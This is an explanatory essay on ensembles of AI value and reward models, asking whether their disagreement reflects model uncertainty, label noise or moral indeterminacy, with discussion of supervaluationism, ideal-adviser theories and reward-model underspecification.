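# Disagreement among AI value models: model uncertainty, label noise or moral indeterminacy

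## What is an ensemble of value models, and what could its disagreement mean?

A value model is a computer model trained, usually on human judgments, to score outcomes, actions or whole societies as better or worse. AI developers use value models to steer their systems, hoping that a score learned from people will match what people care about more closely than any rule a programmer could write. An ensemble is a set of value models whose scores for the same case are compared or combined.

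The members of an ensemble often disagree, and the cause is not obvious from the disagreement. The models may have learned too little, or the people who supplied the judgments may have made mistakes. There may also be several equally good ways of working out what human values amount to, which give different answers in the case at hand, so that there is no fact for the models to get wrong. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to use value models to judge moral change, for instance whether a society improved when it gave up or adopted a practice.

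### How a value model learns from comparisons

The most common kind of value model is the reward model, which scores the outputs of a language model (a program that produces text). Its builders seldom ask people for scores. They show a person two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a scoring function to the answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out the usual recipe, which rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. Then

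$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. Training adjusts $r$ to maximize the average logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each recorded choice.

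The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 4 from one model can't be compared with a score of 4 from another. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is therefore meaningless until the constant is fixed. They fix it by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The constant doesn't affect whether a single model scores $y_2$ above $y_1$.

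If three quarters of the labels on a pair favor one response, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The gap is the same whether every labeler wavered a little or a quarter of them firmly held the opposite view.

This method can be applied to more than chatbot replies. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes, and fitted logistic models that predict a person's choices from those features. A model that scores societies could be trained in the same way, with a question about societies as the prompt and descriptions of two societies as the responses, though it is unclear how far its scores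 could be trusted for societies unlike those in its training data.

### Where the members of an ensemble come from

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same model on the same data several times, each time with a different random seed, a number that determines such things as the model's starting parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with language models, which are first trained at length on general text (pretraining) and then more briefly for a particular task (fine-tuning). They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times with further seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. When such models disagree, it is because the data left room for disagreement, not because the models represent different people or moral outlooks.

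Members can also differ in their data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate portions of one set of human preferences, and used one to steer a language model and the other to measure the quality of its outputs. Members can also be fitted to different people. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, with up to five sessions per person, so their collection includes models of different people and models of the same person on different days. A builder could also fit members to groups, such as one to nurses and another to patients.

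A more ambitious approach is to build members that apply different moral standards. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models based on several normative theories, which are philosophers' general accounts of right and wrong, but acknowledges that its training examples do not precisely match the theories. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) imagines reward models that share a list of objectives but weight them slightly differently, where each set of weights is a permissible way to trade the objectives off.

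In the most demanding version, each member represents an idealization, a specified way of improving a person's values, for example by adding information, consistency and time to reflect. One member might represent what people would endorse if they knew all the relevant medical facts, and another what they would endorse after years of argument with those who disagree with them. This version is difficult because nobody can collect labels from idealized people. In practice, members are likely to differ in several of these ways at once. Two models trained on labels from different annotator groups will usually also have different seeds, so either difference could cause them to disagree.

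### The unanimity test

Suppose there is an ensemble of $n$ value models, $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and a society that has moved from an earlier state $s$ to a later state $s'$. The unanimity test is the following rule:

$$s \to s' \text{ counts as moral progress if and only if } v_i(s') > v_i(s) \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

If every member ranks the later state lower, the matching rule counts the change as decline. If the members split, the rules don't classify the change as either improvement or decline. The rules use only each member's own ordering of the two states, so the arbitrary constant in the scores doesn't affect the result, and different models' scores don't need to be put on a common scale.

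People might want such a test because moral opinion changes all the time, and some of the changes are presumably for the worse. A single model trained on today's judgments is little help in identifying those changes, because it will tend to rate favorably whatever changes led to today's judgments. Calling a change progress seems to require a standard that does more than repeat current opinion. Choosing that standard seems to require a moral theory, and people have long disagreed about moral theories.

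In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that learning from human data does not get around this, because what people do and believe could be mistaken and someone must still decide whose data to use. He sees the central task as finding fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than finding the one true moral theory. The unanimity test seems to offer something similar with little effort. If a utilitarian member, one built around individual rights and one trained on data from devout annotators all rank the later society higher, it seems that nobody has had to decide which of them is right.

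Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* gives a different motive. Philosophers who study the ethics of population size have proved that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain sets of conditions, each of which most people find compelling. A model that assigns every outcome a single number ranks them completely, so it cannot satisfy those sets of conditions, and Eckersley points out that learning the numbers from human feedback does not help. One of his remedies is an objective that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. A unanimity rule does this by ranking a pair only when all the ensemble's members rank it the same way. The rule also has a philosophical counterpart in supervaluationism, the view that a claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible standard.

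Other ways of combining the same models are less strict. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* maximizes expected choiceworthiness. It weights each theory's score for an option by the credence one has in the theory, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. This nearly always yields an answer, but it requires credences in moral theories and a scale that the theories share. The unanimity test was meant to avoid both requirements, but it gives no answer whenever a single model dissents. It also still partly involves a choice of theory, because someone has to decide which models belong in the ensemble, and five near-copies of one model will agree about a great deal.

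### What has been built so far

No published work appears to propose or implement the unanimity test for moral progress. The test is a schema that combines supervaluationism with engineering practice for reward models. Some related work comes close to parts of it.

Wang has already proposed this rule for an AI agent's choices. If all the agent's reward models score the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they conflict, the agent treats the choice as hard, meaning that the options are incommensurable (neither is better, and they are not equal). If two options are equal, slightly improving one should make it the better option. When the models conflict, a slight improvement may not bring them all into agreement, and this persistence is the usual sign of incommensurability. Wang presents the design as a conceptual exploration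 and does not test its feasibility. The proposal also concerns what an agent should choose now, not whether a society got better.

The nearest thing to such an ensemble for moral change over time is *ProgressGym*, a benchmark suite from Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They gathered 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and fine-tuned two language models, a smaller and a larger, on each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each of these 18 models stands in for the people of its century. To compare the models' values, the researchers put 5,104 questions to each model and condense its answers into 19 numbers, which cover matters such as how it chooses between moral rules in a dilemma. They then measure how close two models' values are by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers.

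One of their challenges tests whether an AI system can keep up with values as they shift from century to century. Another tests whether it can anticipate them. On this one, a system scores higher the closer it is to the values of later centuries, and more distant centuries count for more. The third lets the AI system influence the simulated people in turn and compares the resulting history with the real one. The best score on the anticipation challenge, 31.7 out of a possible 45, went to a method that does no forecasting and only retrains the system on each century's preferences in order. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory. They acknowledge that the century models reflect historical value trends only to a limited extent and that the texts, which are almost entirely in English, lack cultural diversity.

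The decisive difference between ProgressGym and the unanimity test is the scoring. ProgressGym measures progress by closeness to what people later came to believe, so a century in which values got worse would set the target just as firmly as one in which they improved. The paper describes this approach as value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. That may be sensible for a benchmark on tracking and prediction, but it cannot distinguish progress from other change, and making that distinction was the whole appeal of the unanimity test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a more recent study using a historical model, reports a preregistered experiment with 240 participants on how people respond to a language model trained on text from before 1930. It does not test whether morals improved.

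### A three–two split

Suppose a society comes to accept assisted dying, and nothing else of moral importance changes. Doctors may now help an adult patient die if the patient understands the decision and asks for it. Most citizens think this is right, though their grandparents thought it was wrong. Five value models score the society before and after the change. Three score the later society higher, and two score it lower.

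Suppose the later society's lead over the earlier one is 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.1 on the five models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the most favorable model gives a probability of about 0.77 that a labeler would prefer the later society, and the least favorable gives 0.25. The change counts as progress by majority vote, and also by the average lead of 0.16 if we treat the five scales as comparable. Under the unanimity test, it counts as neither progress nor decline.

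It is unclear what the user should conclude, because the five numbers don't show why they differ. Eckersley notes a similar ambiguity when a single person cannot say which of two options is better. The person may not know, may be indifferent, or may be torn between aims that cannot be traded off against each other. Eckersley complains that existing systems allow only for the first two. The disagreement among the five models also has three possible explanations.

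The split may reflect model uncertainty, meaning that we don't know which model fits the target. In that case there is a correct verdict on the two societies, at least two of the five models have missed it, and the user should gather more comparisons on similar cases and train again. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this as part of training. They sent human judges the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions varied most, though they called the method crude and found that it hurt performance on some tasks. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) also assumes a hidden "true" answer behind the moral judgments of several language models, and adjusts the models that stray far from the pooled estimate.

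The disagreement may instead come from label noise, which is random error in the human judgments. Some labelers may have been tired or careless, or answered the same question differently on different days, and their errors made the models disagree. The user should then repeat the questions and screen out inattentive answers. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20 percent of the time, although some of those changes may have been reconsideration rather than error.

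The split may instead reflect moral indeterminacy. In that case, each of the five models faithfully represents an admissible idealization, meaning one that no further fact or reason rules out. These idealizations disagree about assisted dying, and there is no fact about which verdict is correct. More data and more careful labelers would only reproduce the split. The user should stop looking for a correct verdict, report that the change is neither determinately progress nor determinately not progress, and leave the question of what the law should be to some other procedure, such as a vote.

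## When is a moral question indeterminate rather than merely unsettled?

People can argue about assisted dying for generations even if one side is wrong, so a long dispute is weak evidence that there is no right answer. The question is indeterminate, rather than merely unsettled, only if admissible idealizations of people would still disagree no matter how much anyone learned. Whether any question meets that standard depends on what idealizing a person involves and whether it would lead everyone to the same answer.

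### Ideal advisers

Philosophers turned to idealization largely to explain what is good for a person. Her actual wants are a poor guide, because people often want things by mistake. A man who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, would stop if he knew what it was. Full-information theories, as Norlin (1995) summarizes them, roughly equate a person's good with whatever she would want for herself after coming to grasp completely, in thought and in imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go.

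Richard Brandt's version starts from the wants a person would have after going through all the available relevant information. Velleman (1988) discusses this process, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton's version is based on what the fully informed self would want the actual self to want. Rosati (1995) groups such theories as "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

*Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) illustrates the difference between treating an ideal self as an adviser and treating it as an example to copy. Suppose a man cares only about having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible over his life, and an apple would serve him better than a chocolate. His ideal self would simply eat the apple, but the actual man can resist the chocolate only by hurting himself. If that pain would outweigh the benefit of choosing the apple, his ideal self would advise him to eat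 the chocolate.

Some philosophers extend the approach from a person's good to morality. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) examines accounts on which moral facts consist in the idealized preferences of a community of advisers. He asks whether these advisers could still rank the alternatives differently, and what would follow for moral facts if they did. An ensemble whose members each represent an idealized adviser would roughly correspond to that community.

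Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* calls the general view idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have the right attitude towards it after some idealizing procedure. The "because" distinguishes this from the view that things have value independently of anyone's attitudes and that idealized people value them because they see this. If that were so, idealization would be a good way to find out the truth, and if two idealized people disagreed, at least one of them would have missed something. But if the idealized attitudes are what make things valuable, there is no independent truth for either of them to have missed.

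### How one person can have several idealized selves

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its goals. An engineer could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check that the slot still held the same goal. People have no such slot, and their beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together and often conflict. An idealizing procedure has to turn these into coherent values, so it can't start from coherent values and preserve them.

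The result may depend on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose the idealized self of Anna, a nurse, must have every relevant experience, including a year with patients who beg for help to die and a year in a religious community that cares for the dying. If she starts with the patients, she may arrive at the community convinced that its teaching is cruel. If she starts with the community, she may hear the patients' pleas as requests for company and better pain relief. She ends up with the same information either way, but she interprets the later experience in light of the earlier one, so her two possible selves disagree about assisted dying.

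Carlsmith points out that ordinary lives often work like this. Whom someone happens to meet can shape what she reads, where she lives and what she comes to value. He doesn't claim to know that the effect would persist under full information. He also finds it unclear which experiences the procedure should include. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes.

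The procedure also has to resolve a person's inner conflicts, and there are many ways to do that. Moral philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. This leaves open how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition. In science, we could choose the weighting that most often leads to the truth. But if the procedure itself makes its outcome correct, we have no separate truth to check the weighting against.

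The person's present attitudes may not settle which procedure to use, because she may be torn about that too. If she did choose based on them, she would have no way to discover that she had chosen badly. Her idealized self could choose only if we already knew which idealized self to consult. Carlsmith notes that people who come out of a procedure will often endorse it, and that a thorough enough brainwashing would also produce this endorsement.

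Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that we can't pick the best candidate by asking which one a sufficiently well-informed self would choose. Rosati describes why this approach appeals. A self who knew what each of her possible lives would be like could apparently compare lives that otherwise seem impossible to compare. But in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel objects that the limitations full information removes are part of what lets us value things as we do. A person may be able to value a lifelong vow, for instance, partly because she doesn't vividly feel the pull of every life it rules out. A self who feels the pull of them all may be unable to appreciate the vow, and if she does appreciate it as the person does, she isn't neutral. The informed self's preferences may also lack authority over the person. According to Norlin, Rosati argues that a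 person's good must connect with what she cares about, and the preferences of so remote a self may not.

None of this proves that idealized selves would disagree about assisted dying. Nobody has carried out such an idealization, and Carlsmith allows that many different procedures may produce much the same result. He also expects any disagreement to be partial. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want him to torture cats or devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing either would be a mistake even if the selves disagreed about much else. Loeb (1995) concludes from a range of problems that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach. A supervaluationist can draw the milder conclusion that a moral question has a determinate answer exactly when the selves agree on it.

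### Would fully rational people converge?

There would be no such gaps if all fully rational people wanted the same things. Smith defended this view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person's basic desires escape rational criticism only if they are suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. People with very different desires can meet those conditions, so he added the condition that desirable things are those that all possible people, not just actual ones, would converge on wanting if their desires escaped criticism. If all actual people happened to want nothing but pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and people who happened to agree on something else would have a different morality.

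Smith expected convergence because arguments change people's beliefs about what is desirable, and a coherent person's desires follow those beliefs. He thought people's views would grow closer as religious thinking declined and critical thinking improved, and that ideal reasoners would want the same things for their own sake.

In his 2024 article, Smith calls this attempt a failure, because making beliefs fit together gives good results only if the beliefs were credible to begin with. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find satisfactory grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best overall outcomes, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who wants people to live by principles they can justify to one another. To show that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, we would have to prove that he started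 from bad premises. We can't do this by appealing to what is really desirable, because Smith needed the convergence of ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable. In the book he had tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he couldn't define either fault without assuming the answer.

Smith still believes that all agents capable of reflection have the same moral obligations, and he now derives them from what an agent is. The concept of an agent comes with a standard for ranking agents, much as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and do it robustly rather than by luck. If an agent's reasons come only from his own desires, as followers of David Hume hold, then acting on today's reasons may stop him from acting on next year's, and other people may have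 reason to get in his way. He would succeed more reliably if he and everyone else wanted all agents to have the capacity to learn about the world and get what they want. They would also need to want not to interfere when agents exercise that capacity, provided those agents don't interfere with others. Smith concludes that an agent who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism.

A Humean can accept that agents would succeed more reliably if everyone had these desires, and still deny that a person without them has made a mistake. Smith finds this paradoxical, because an agent needs the desires to be ideal. Even if he is right, his argument may not settle assisted dying. A doctor who helps a patient die does what the patient wants, but also ends the patient's capacity to learn or pursue anything, so the two desires seem to conflict. Smith leaves the ideal agent to balance them according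 to their strengths, and two agents with both desires might balance them differently. If so, his argument would exclude idealized selves who are indifferent to other people's capacities, but would still leave more than one admissible idealization.

### Spread and muddle in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) faced the same difficulty in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* when he tried to specify a goal for a very powerful AI. He proposed that the AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes would agree. He knew that the extrapolation might not give a clear result, even for one person, and named two separate measures for this.

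His term "spread" describes cases where a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable, intractable or random, such as a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. (The spread of an ensemble is instead the amount by which its members differ on a case.) "Muddle" measures self-contradiction. Someone is muddled if she wouldn't want a banana once she had one, but would complain indignantly if she didn't get one. Either can occur without the other, because the muddled person's reactions may be entirely predictable, and a person whose wish for a banana depends on chance needn't contradict herself.

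Neither spread nor muddle identifies moral indeterminacy. A 30 percent chance that a person would want something might depend on something quantum-random, on something fixed but unknown, or on a computation too long to carry out. In the last two cases there is a fact about what the person would want, so the spread reflects ignorance. Muddle is a conflict within one person's wishes, whereas indeterminacy requires several admissible ways of idealizing the person, each of which may be free of conflict. Yudkowsky calls the measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

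The essay comes closest to describing moral indeterminacy where it says that some of humanity's possible futures may depend on decisions people haven't made yet, and that the AI should leave options open in such cases. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. An AI could follow that restriction without finding out why the remaining wishes differ.

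### What is true when admissible standards disagree

Suppose that all five models in the assisted-dying example do represent admissible idealizations, and that models 1, 2 and 3 are the ones that rank the later society higher. Let $T_i$ be the set of claims that are true by the standard of model $i$. For a supervaluationist, the determinate truths are the claims that belong to all these sets:

$$T = T_1 \cap T_2 \cap T_3 \cap T_4 \cap T_5.$$

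Neither the claim that the later society is better nor its denial is in the intersection, because each is false by some standard. The claim that the later society either is or isn't better is in the intersection, because it is true by every standard. A supervaluationist can therefore accept that the change either was or wasn't progress, while denying that either half is determinately true.

Epistemicists hold that exactly one standard is correct, even if nobody can know which. If it is standard $k$, then $T = T_k$. Timothy Williamson defended this view of vague words in 1994. He argued that a sharp line separates people who are bald from people who aren't, and we just don't know where it is. An epistemicist about morality would hold that assisted dying either was progress or wasn't, and that either two or three of the models are wrong.

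List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, compare these views with other ways of handling conflicting standards. They use the mathematics of judgment aggregation, which deals with how a group such as a court or an expert panel can combine its members' opinions, and put standards in the place of members. They begin with five conditions on a rule that takes the verdicts of all the standards and determines what is true overall:

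- The rule gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent sets of verdicts (unrestricted domain).
- Whatever follows logically from true claims is also true (consequence-closed truth).
- If the standards agree about every claim, their shared verdicts are the truth (global unanimity preservation).
- Whether a claim is true overall depends only on the standards' verdicts on that claim, and not on their verdicts on other claims (sentence-wise independence).
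- Every standard makes a difference to the result in at least one possible case (sensitivity).

Supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five conditions, by their Theorem 1. None of the conditions requires every claim to be true or false, so the rule can leave some claims neither true nor false.

For Theorem 4, List and colleagues also require the overall verdicts to be consistent and to make every claim either true or false. They keep the conditions on domain, unanimity and independence but have to drop sensitivity because, by Theorem 3, no rule can meet this stronger demand on truth and still let every standard matter. The only rules that remain are those on which one fixed standard decides everything, which is the structure of epistemicism. The same result implies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, on which only dictatorship can turn individual rankings of three or more options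 into a group ranking under some minimal conditions.

A second moral change helps show why the theorems hold. Suppose the society also begins to pay kidney donors, and this is progress by the standards of models 3, 4 and 5.

| | Assisted dying was progress | Paying donors was progress | Both were progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | true | false | false |
| Model 3 | true | true | true |
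| Models 4 and 5 | false | true | false |
| Majority vote | true | true | false |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither |
| Model 4 decides | false | true | false |

By majority vote each change was progress but it is false that both were, which violates the condition on logical consequence.

The proof generalizes this problem. Because of independence, a rule amounts to a collection of groups of standards, where agreement within any one group is enough to make a claim true. List and colleagues show that this collection has to be the same for every claim. If models 1, 2 and 3 are enough, and models 3, 4 and 5 are enough, then both changes were progress, so the claim that both were progress must be true. That claim is true only by model 3's standard, so model 3 must be enough alone. The overlap of any two sufficient groups must likewise be sufficient. With a finite number of standards,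 we can keep taking overlaps until we reach a smallest group, and a claim is true exactly when everyone in that group agrees on it. Sensitivity requires this group to include every standard, so the rule is the intersection.

Now suppose that every claim must be true or false. Then however we divide the standards into two camps, one camp must be enough to decide the matter. If the smallest group that is enough had two or more members, we could put one of them in one camp and all the other standards in the other. If that member were enough alone, it would form a smaller group. If the other standards were enough, their overlap with the original group would also be enough, and it too would be smaller. Both cases are impossible, so the smallest group has only one member.

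If we accept the conditions of Theorem 1, neither verdict in the 3–2 split is determinately true. To insist on a yes or no while keeping the other conditions of Theorem 4, we must hold that one standard is decisive, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. If it is model 4's standard, the change wasn't progress, although three of the five models rank the later society higher.

The theorems apply only if the standards together determine what is true. That assumption makes sense when the models faithfully represent admissible idealizations, but not when they are estimates of something else, since all five could then be wrong and no way of combining their verdicts would change that. So the theorems can't show that a particular split is a case of indeterminacy unless we first decide whether the models are standards or estimates. Theorem 4 also requires a finite number of standards. If there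 are infinitely many, as there could be if idealizations differ by degrees, other rules meet its conditions, though nobody can construct them explicitly. Theorem 1 holds whether the number of standards is finite or infinite.

One can also reject some of the conditions. Some philosophers dislike the idea that "it was progress or it wasn't" can be true when neither half is true. They can give up independence and determine a complex claim's status from that of its parts, which leaves this claim without a truth value too. Replacing the condition on logical consequence with its mirror image, which concerns claims that are not true, leads to subvaluationism. On that view, a claim is true if it is true by at least one standard, so "it was progress" and "it wasn't progress" are both true.

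Another option is to give up the unrestricted domain. If the five models differed only in how they weigh a patient's choice against the preservation of life, they might line up along the same scale for every claim, and majority verdicts would then be consistent. List and colleagues think that standards for one vague word such as "bald" might line up this way, but see no reason to expect it in more complicated cases.

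### What the indeterminacy would consist in

List and colleagues stay neutral about where conflicting standards come from. On semantic views, the source is moral language. People's use of "better" doesn't settle exactly which standard it refers to, just as their use of "bald" doesn't settle an exact number of hairs. One worry is that people who argue about assisted dying seem to be arguing about more than a word.

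On ontic views, the moral facts themselves are incomplete, even if the meaning of "better" is perfectly clear. This fits the seriousness of the argument, but it is hard to explain what an incomplete moral fact would be.

On epistemic views, every moral question has an answer, but we don't know all the answers. Defenders have to explain what makes one standard correct when no discoverable fact or reason favors it. This is especially hard on an ideal-adviser theory, where idealized attitudes make things valuable and there may be several sets of those attitudes.

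Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes such as desires and do not primarily describe facts. Smith discusses this view under the name of non-cognitivism. An expressivist could call a question indeterminate if a person could make her attitudes as coherent and general as possible and still be free to answer it either way. The expressivist then has to distinguish this person from someone who hasn't made up her mind.

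The epistemic view makes it hard to recognize indeterminacy by whether disagreement persists. If one standard is correct but nobody could ever discover which, the models will stay split however much data they get, just as they would if no standard were correct.

### Is "admissible" too vague to be useful?

Supervaluationism depends on a distinction between admissible and inadmissible idealizations, which seems as vague as the distinction between bald and not bald. Giving people accurate medical information is clearly an admissible way to improve their values, and hitting them on the head until they approve of everything is clearly inadmissible. It is much less clear whether we may keep a devout person away from the book most likely to destroy her faith. If "admissible" has no sharp boundary, neither does "true on every admissible standard". The supervaluationist therefore seems to have explained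 one vague term with another, and the theorems don't help, because List and colleagues take the set of standards as given.

The usual reply is to accept that "admissible" is vague and apply supervaluationism to that word too. We can then draw the boundary between admissible and inadmissible standards in several acceptable places. A claim is clearly determinate if it is true by every admissible standard wherever we draw the boundary. It is clearly indeterminate if some admissible standards conflict over it wherever we draw the boundary. If the claim is true by every admissible standard under some boundaries, but the standards conflict over it under others, it is indeterminate whether the claim is determinate.

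Suppose models 4 and 5 represent idealizations that protect people's faith from challenge, and these are borderline cases of admissibility. The other three models agree that the change was progress, so it was determinately progress if we exclude models 4 and 5, but not if we include them. A supervaluationist should then avoid reporting that the question is indeterminate, because it is unclear whether it is.

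The damage is limited, since adding standards can only remove determinate truths. If every standard in set $A$ is also in set $B$, then

$$\bigcap_{i \in B} T_i \subseteq \bigcap_{i \in A} T_i.$$

A claim that is true throughout a very broad set is also true throughout any smaller set drawn from it. So we can say that torturing cats for fun is wrong without knowing the set's exact boundary.

A critic can ask how much the set may reasonably include, and the same problem then arises for the set itself. Supervaluationists can answer that we have to describe vagueness in a language that is itself vague, and that a vague description can still be accurate. Carlsmith similarly accepts a good deal of indeterminacy in idealization, and remarks that there really are bald people even though it is indeterminate exactly who is bald.

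This reply works better for baldness than for morality. Competent speakers largely agree about which cut-offs for "bald" would be absurd, and it matters little which of the others we choose. People who disagree about assisted dying may also disagree about whether an idealized person should be detached or compassionate, or how far she should trust her intuitions over a simple principle. Carlsmith suspects that any detailed choice of procedure will involve value judgments that the facts don't settle. Similarly, Smith couldn't tell whether Shinger or Shcanlon was the better reasoner without assuming moral conclusions. Someone who calls an opponent's idealization inadmissible may just be repeating the original moral disagreement.

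Supervaluationism can still be correct as a theory of truth despite this, but it doesn't provide a list of admissible standards. An ensemble can hide this problem because its builder always ends up with a definite list of members. The unanimity test will then give a definite answer even if it was indeterminate which members to include.

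## Why do value models trained on the same data disagree?

Five value models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds are five estimates of how people would answer the comparison questions, not five moral standards. They can still split three to two over assisted dying if the comparisons included nothing like it.

### Underspecification

Underspecification is the condition in which training data fit several models equally well although these differ on new cases. Suppose a value model scores a society by two features, how much control patients have over their treatment ($c$) and how well the law protects them from pressure by others ($p$):

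$$v = w_c\,c + w_p\,p.$$

Suppose also that in every pair of societies the labelers saw, the society that gave patients more control also protected them better, by the same amount $t$. The gap between the two scores is then $(w_c + w_p)\,t$, so we can learn only about the sum of the weights from the labels. A model with weights 2 and 1 makes the same predictions for these pairs as a model with weights 1 and 2. But if a law on assisted dying raises control by one unit and lowers protection by one unit, the gap becomes $w_c - w_p$, which is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. A few comparisons of societies where control and protection don't differ by the same amount might show which model is right about what people would say, whereas even a million more of the old kind wouldn't.

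Reward models have millions or billions of weights, so many settings of those weights fit any set of labels about equally well. The random seed influences which one training reaches.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect with their 25 reward models, which differed only in their seeds. The models were versions of T5, a Google language model, with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. For two tasks, they learned from human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) or of an assistant's replies (Helpfulness). For the third (XSum/NLI), they learned from labels on single examples to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source.

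The first measurement was accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The table gives the mean accuracy of the 25 models, in percent, and the standard deviation across them.

| Parameters | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

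Models with the same accuracy can give different answers, so the choice among the 25 models may matter more than a developer would think from these figures alone. Two models that each get 34 percent of the comparisons wrong could in principle disagree on 68 percent of them, if they never made the same mistake.

In the next test, a language model wrote several responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. With 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time. This was true for both Reddit summaries and assistant replies, at all three model sizes. Two models choosing at random would differ 15 times out of 16, and several of the responses may have been about equally good, so the disagreement is less worrying than it sounds.

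Eisenstein and colleagues had a reward model pick the response it scored highest out of 16. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed gave these picks lower scores, and models with different pretraining seeds scored them significantly lower still. The gap didn't disappear in the larger models. Part of it comes from selection, because the highest-scoring response is often one that the model overrates, and a model with different errors will not overrate the same response. When they used a reward model to train a language model, the reward models' rankings of the language model's outputs became less alike as training went on, especially when only a weak penalty kept the language model close to its starting point.

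Some evidence suggests that this disagreement was partly error. Reddit summaries chosen by the average score of an ensemble of five of the largest models, each with a different pretraining seed, beat the original language model's summaries on 90 percent of prompts, according to a bigger reward model. The figure was 87.3 percent for ensembles of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3 percent for the average single model. We would expect this if averaging partly cancels out the models' separate mistakes. The bigger reward model was trained on the same preference data, which could have biased the comparison, but a language model that was not trained on those data also judged single models significantly worse than ensembles.

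### Spread that comes from an arbitrary constant

Some of the spread in an ensemble comes only from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, not from different preferences. Suppose one model scores two responses 7 and 5, and another scores them 3 and 1. The models differ by four points on each response, but both score the first response two points higher than the second. The correction that Eisenstein and colleagues used would move both models' scores towards 1 and −1, which would remove the apparent disagreement.

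In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured how much reward models still disagree once any constant added to both responses' scores is removed. They trained ten reward models on the same data and scored pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Scores ranged from 1 to 20. For each pair, they computed the variance across the ten models of the preferred response's score, and then the variance of the difference between that score and the rejected response's, which cancels the constant.

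| Domain | Mean variance of lead | Mean variance of score | Median variance of lead | Median variance of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.09 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 4.44 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 4.53 |
| Safety | 1.56 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 5.14 |
| Chat | 2.37 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 3.81 |

The difference between a model's scores for the two responses varies less than the individual scores in every domain, and on Reasoning it hardly varies at all. If the model's errors on the two responses were independent, the difference would vary about twice as much as a single score. Almost all of the apparent disagreement about reasoning came from offsets that don't affect which response scores higher.

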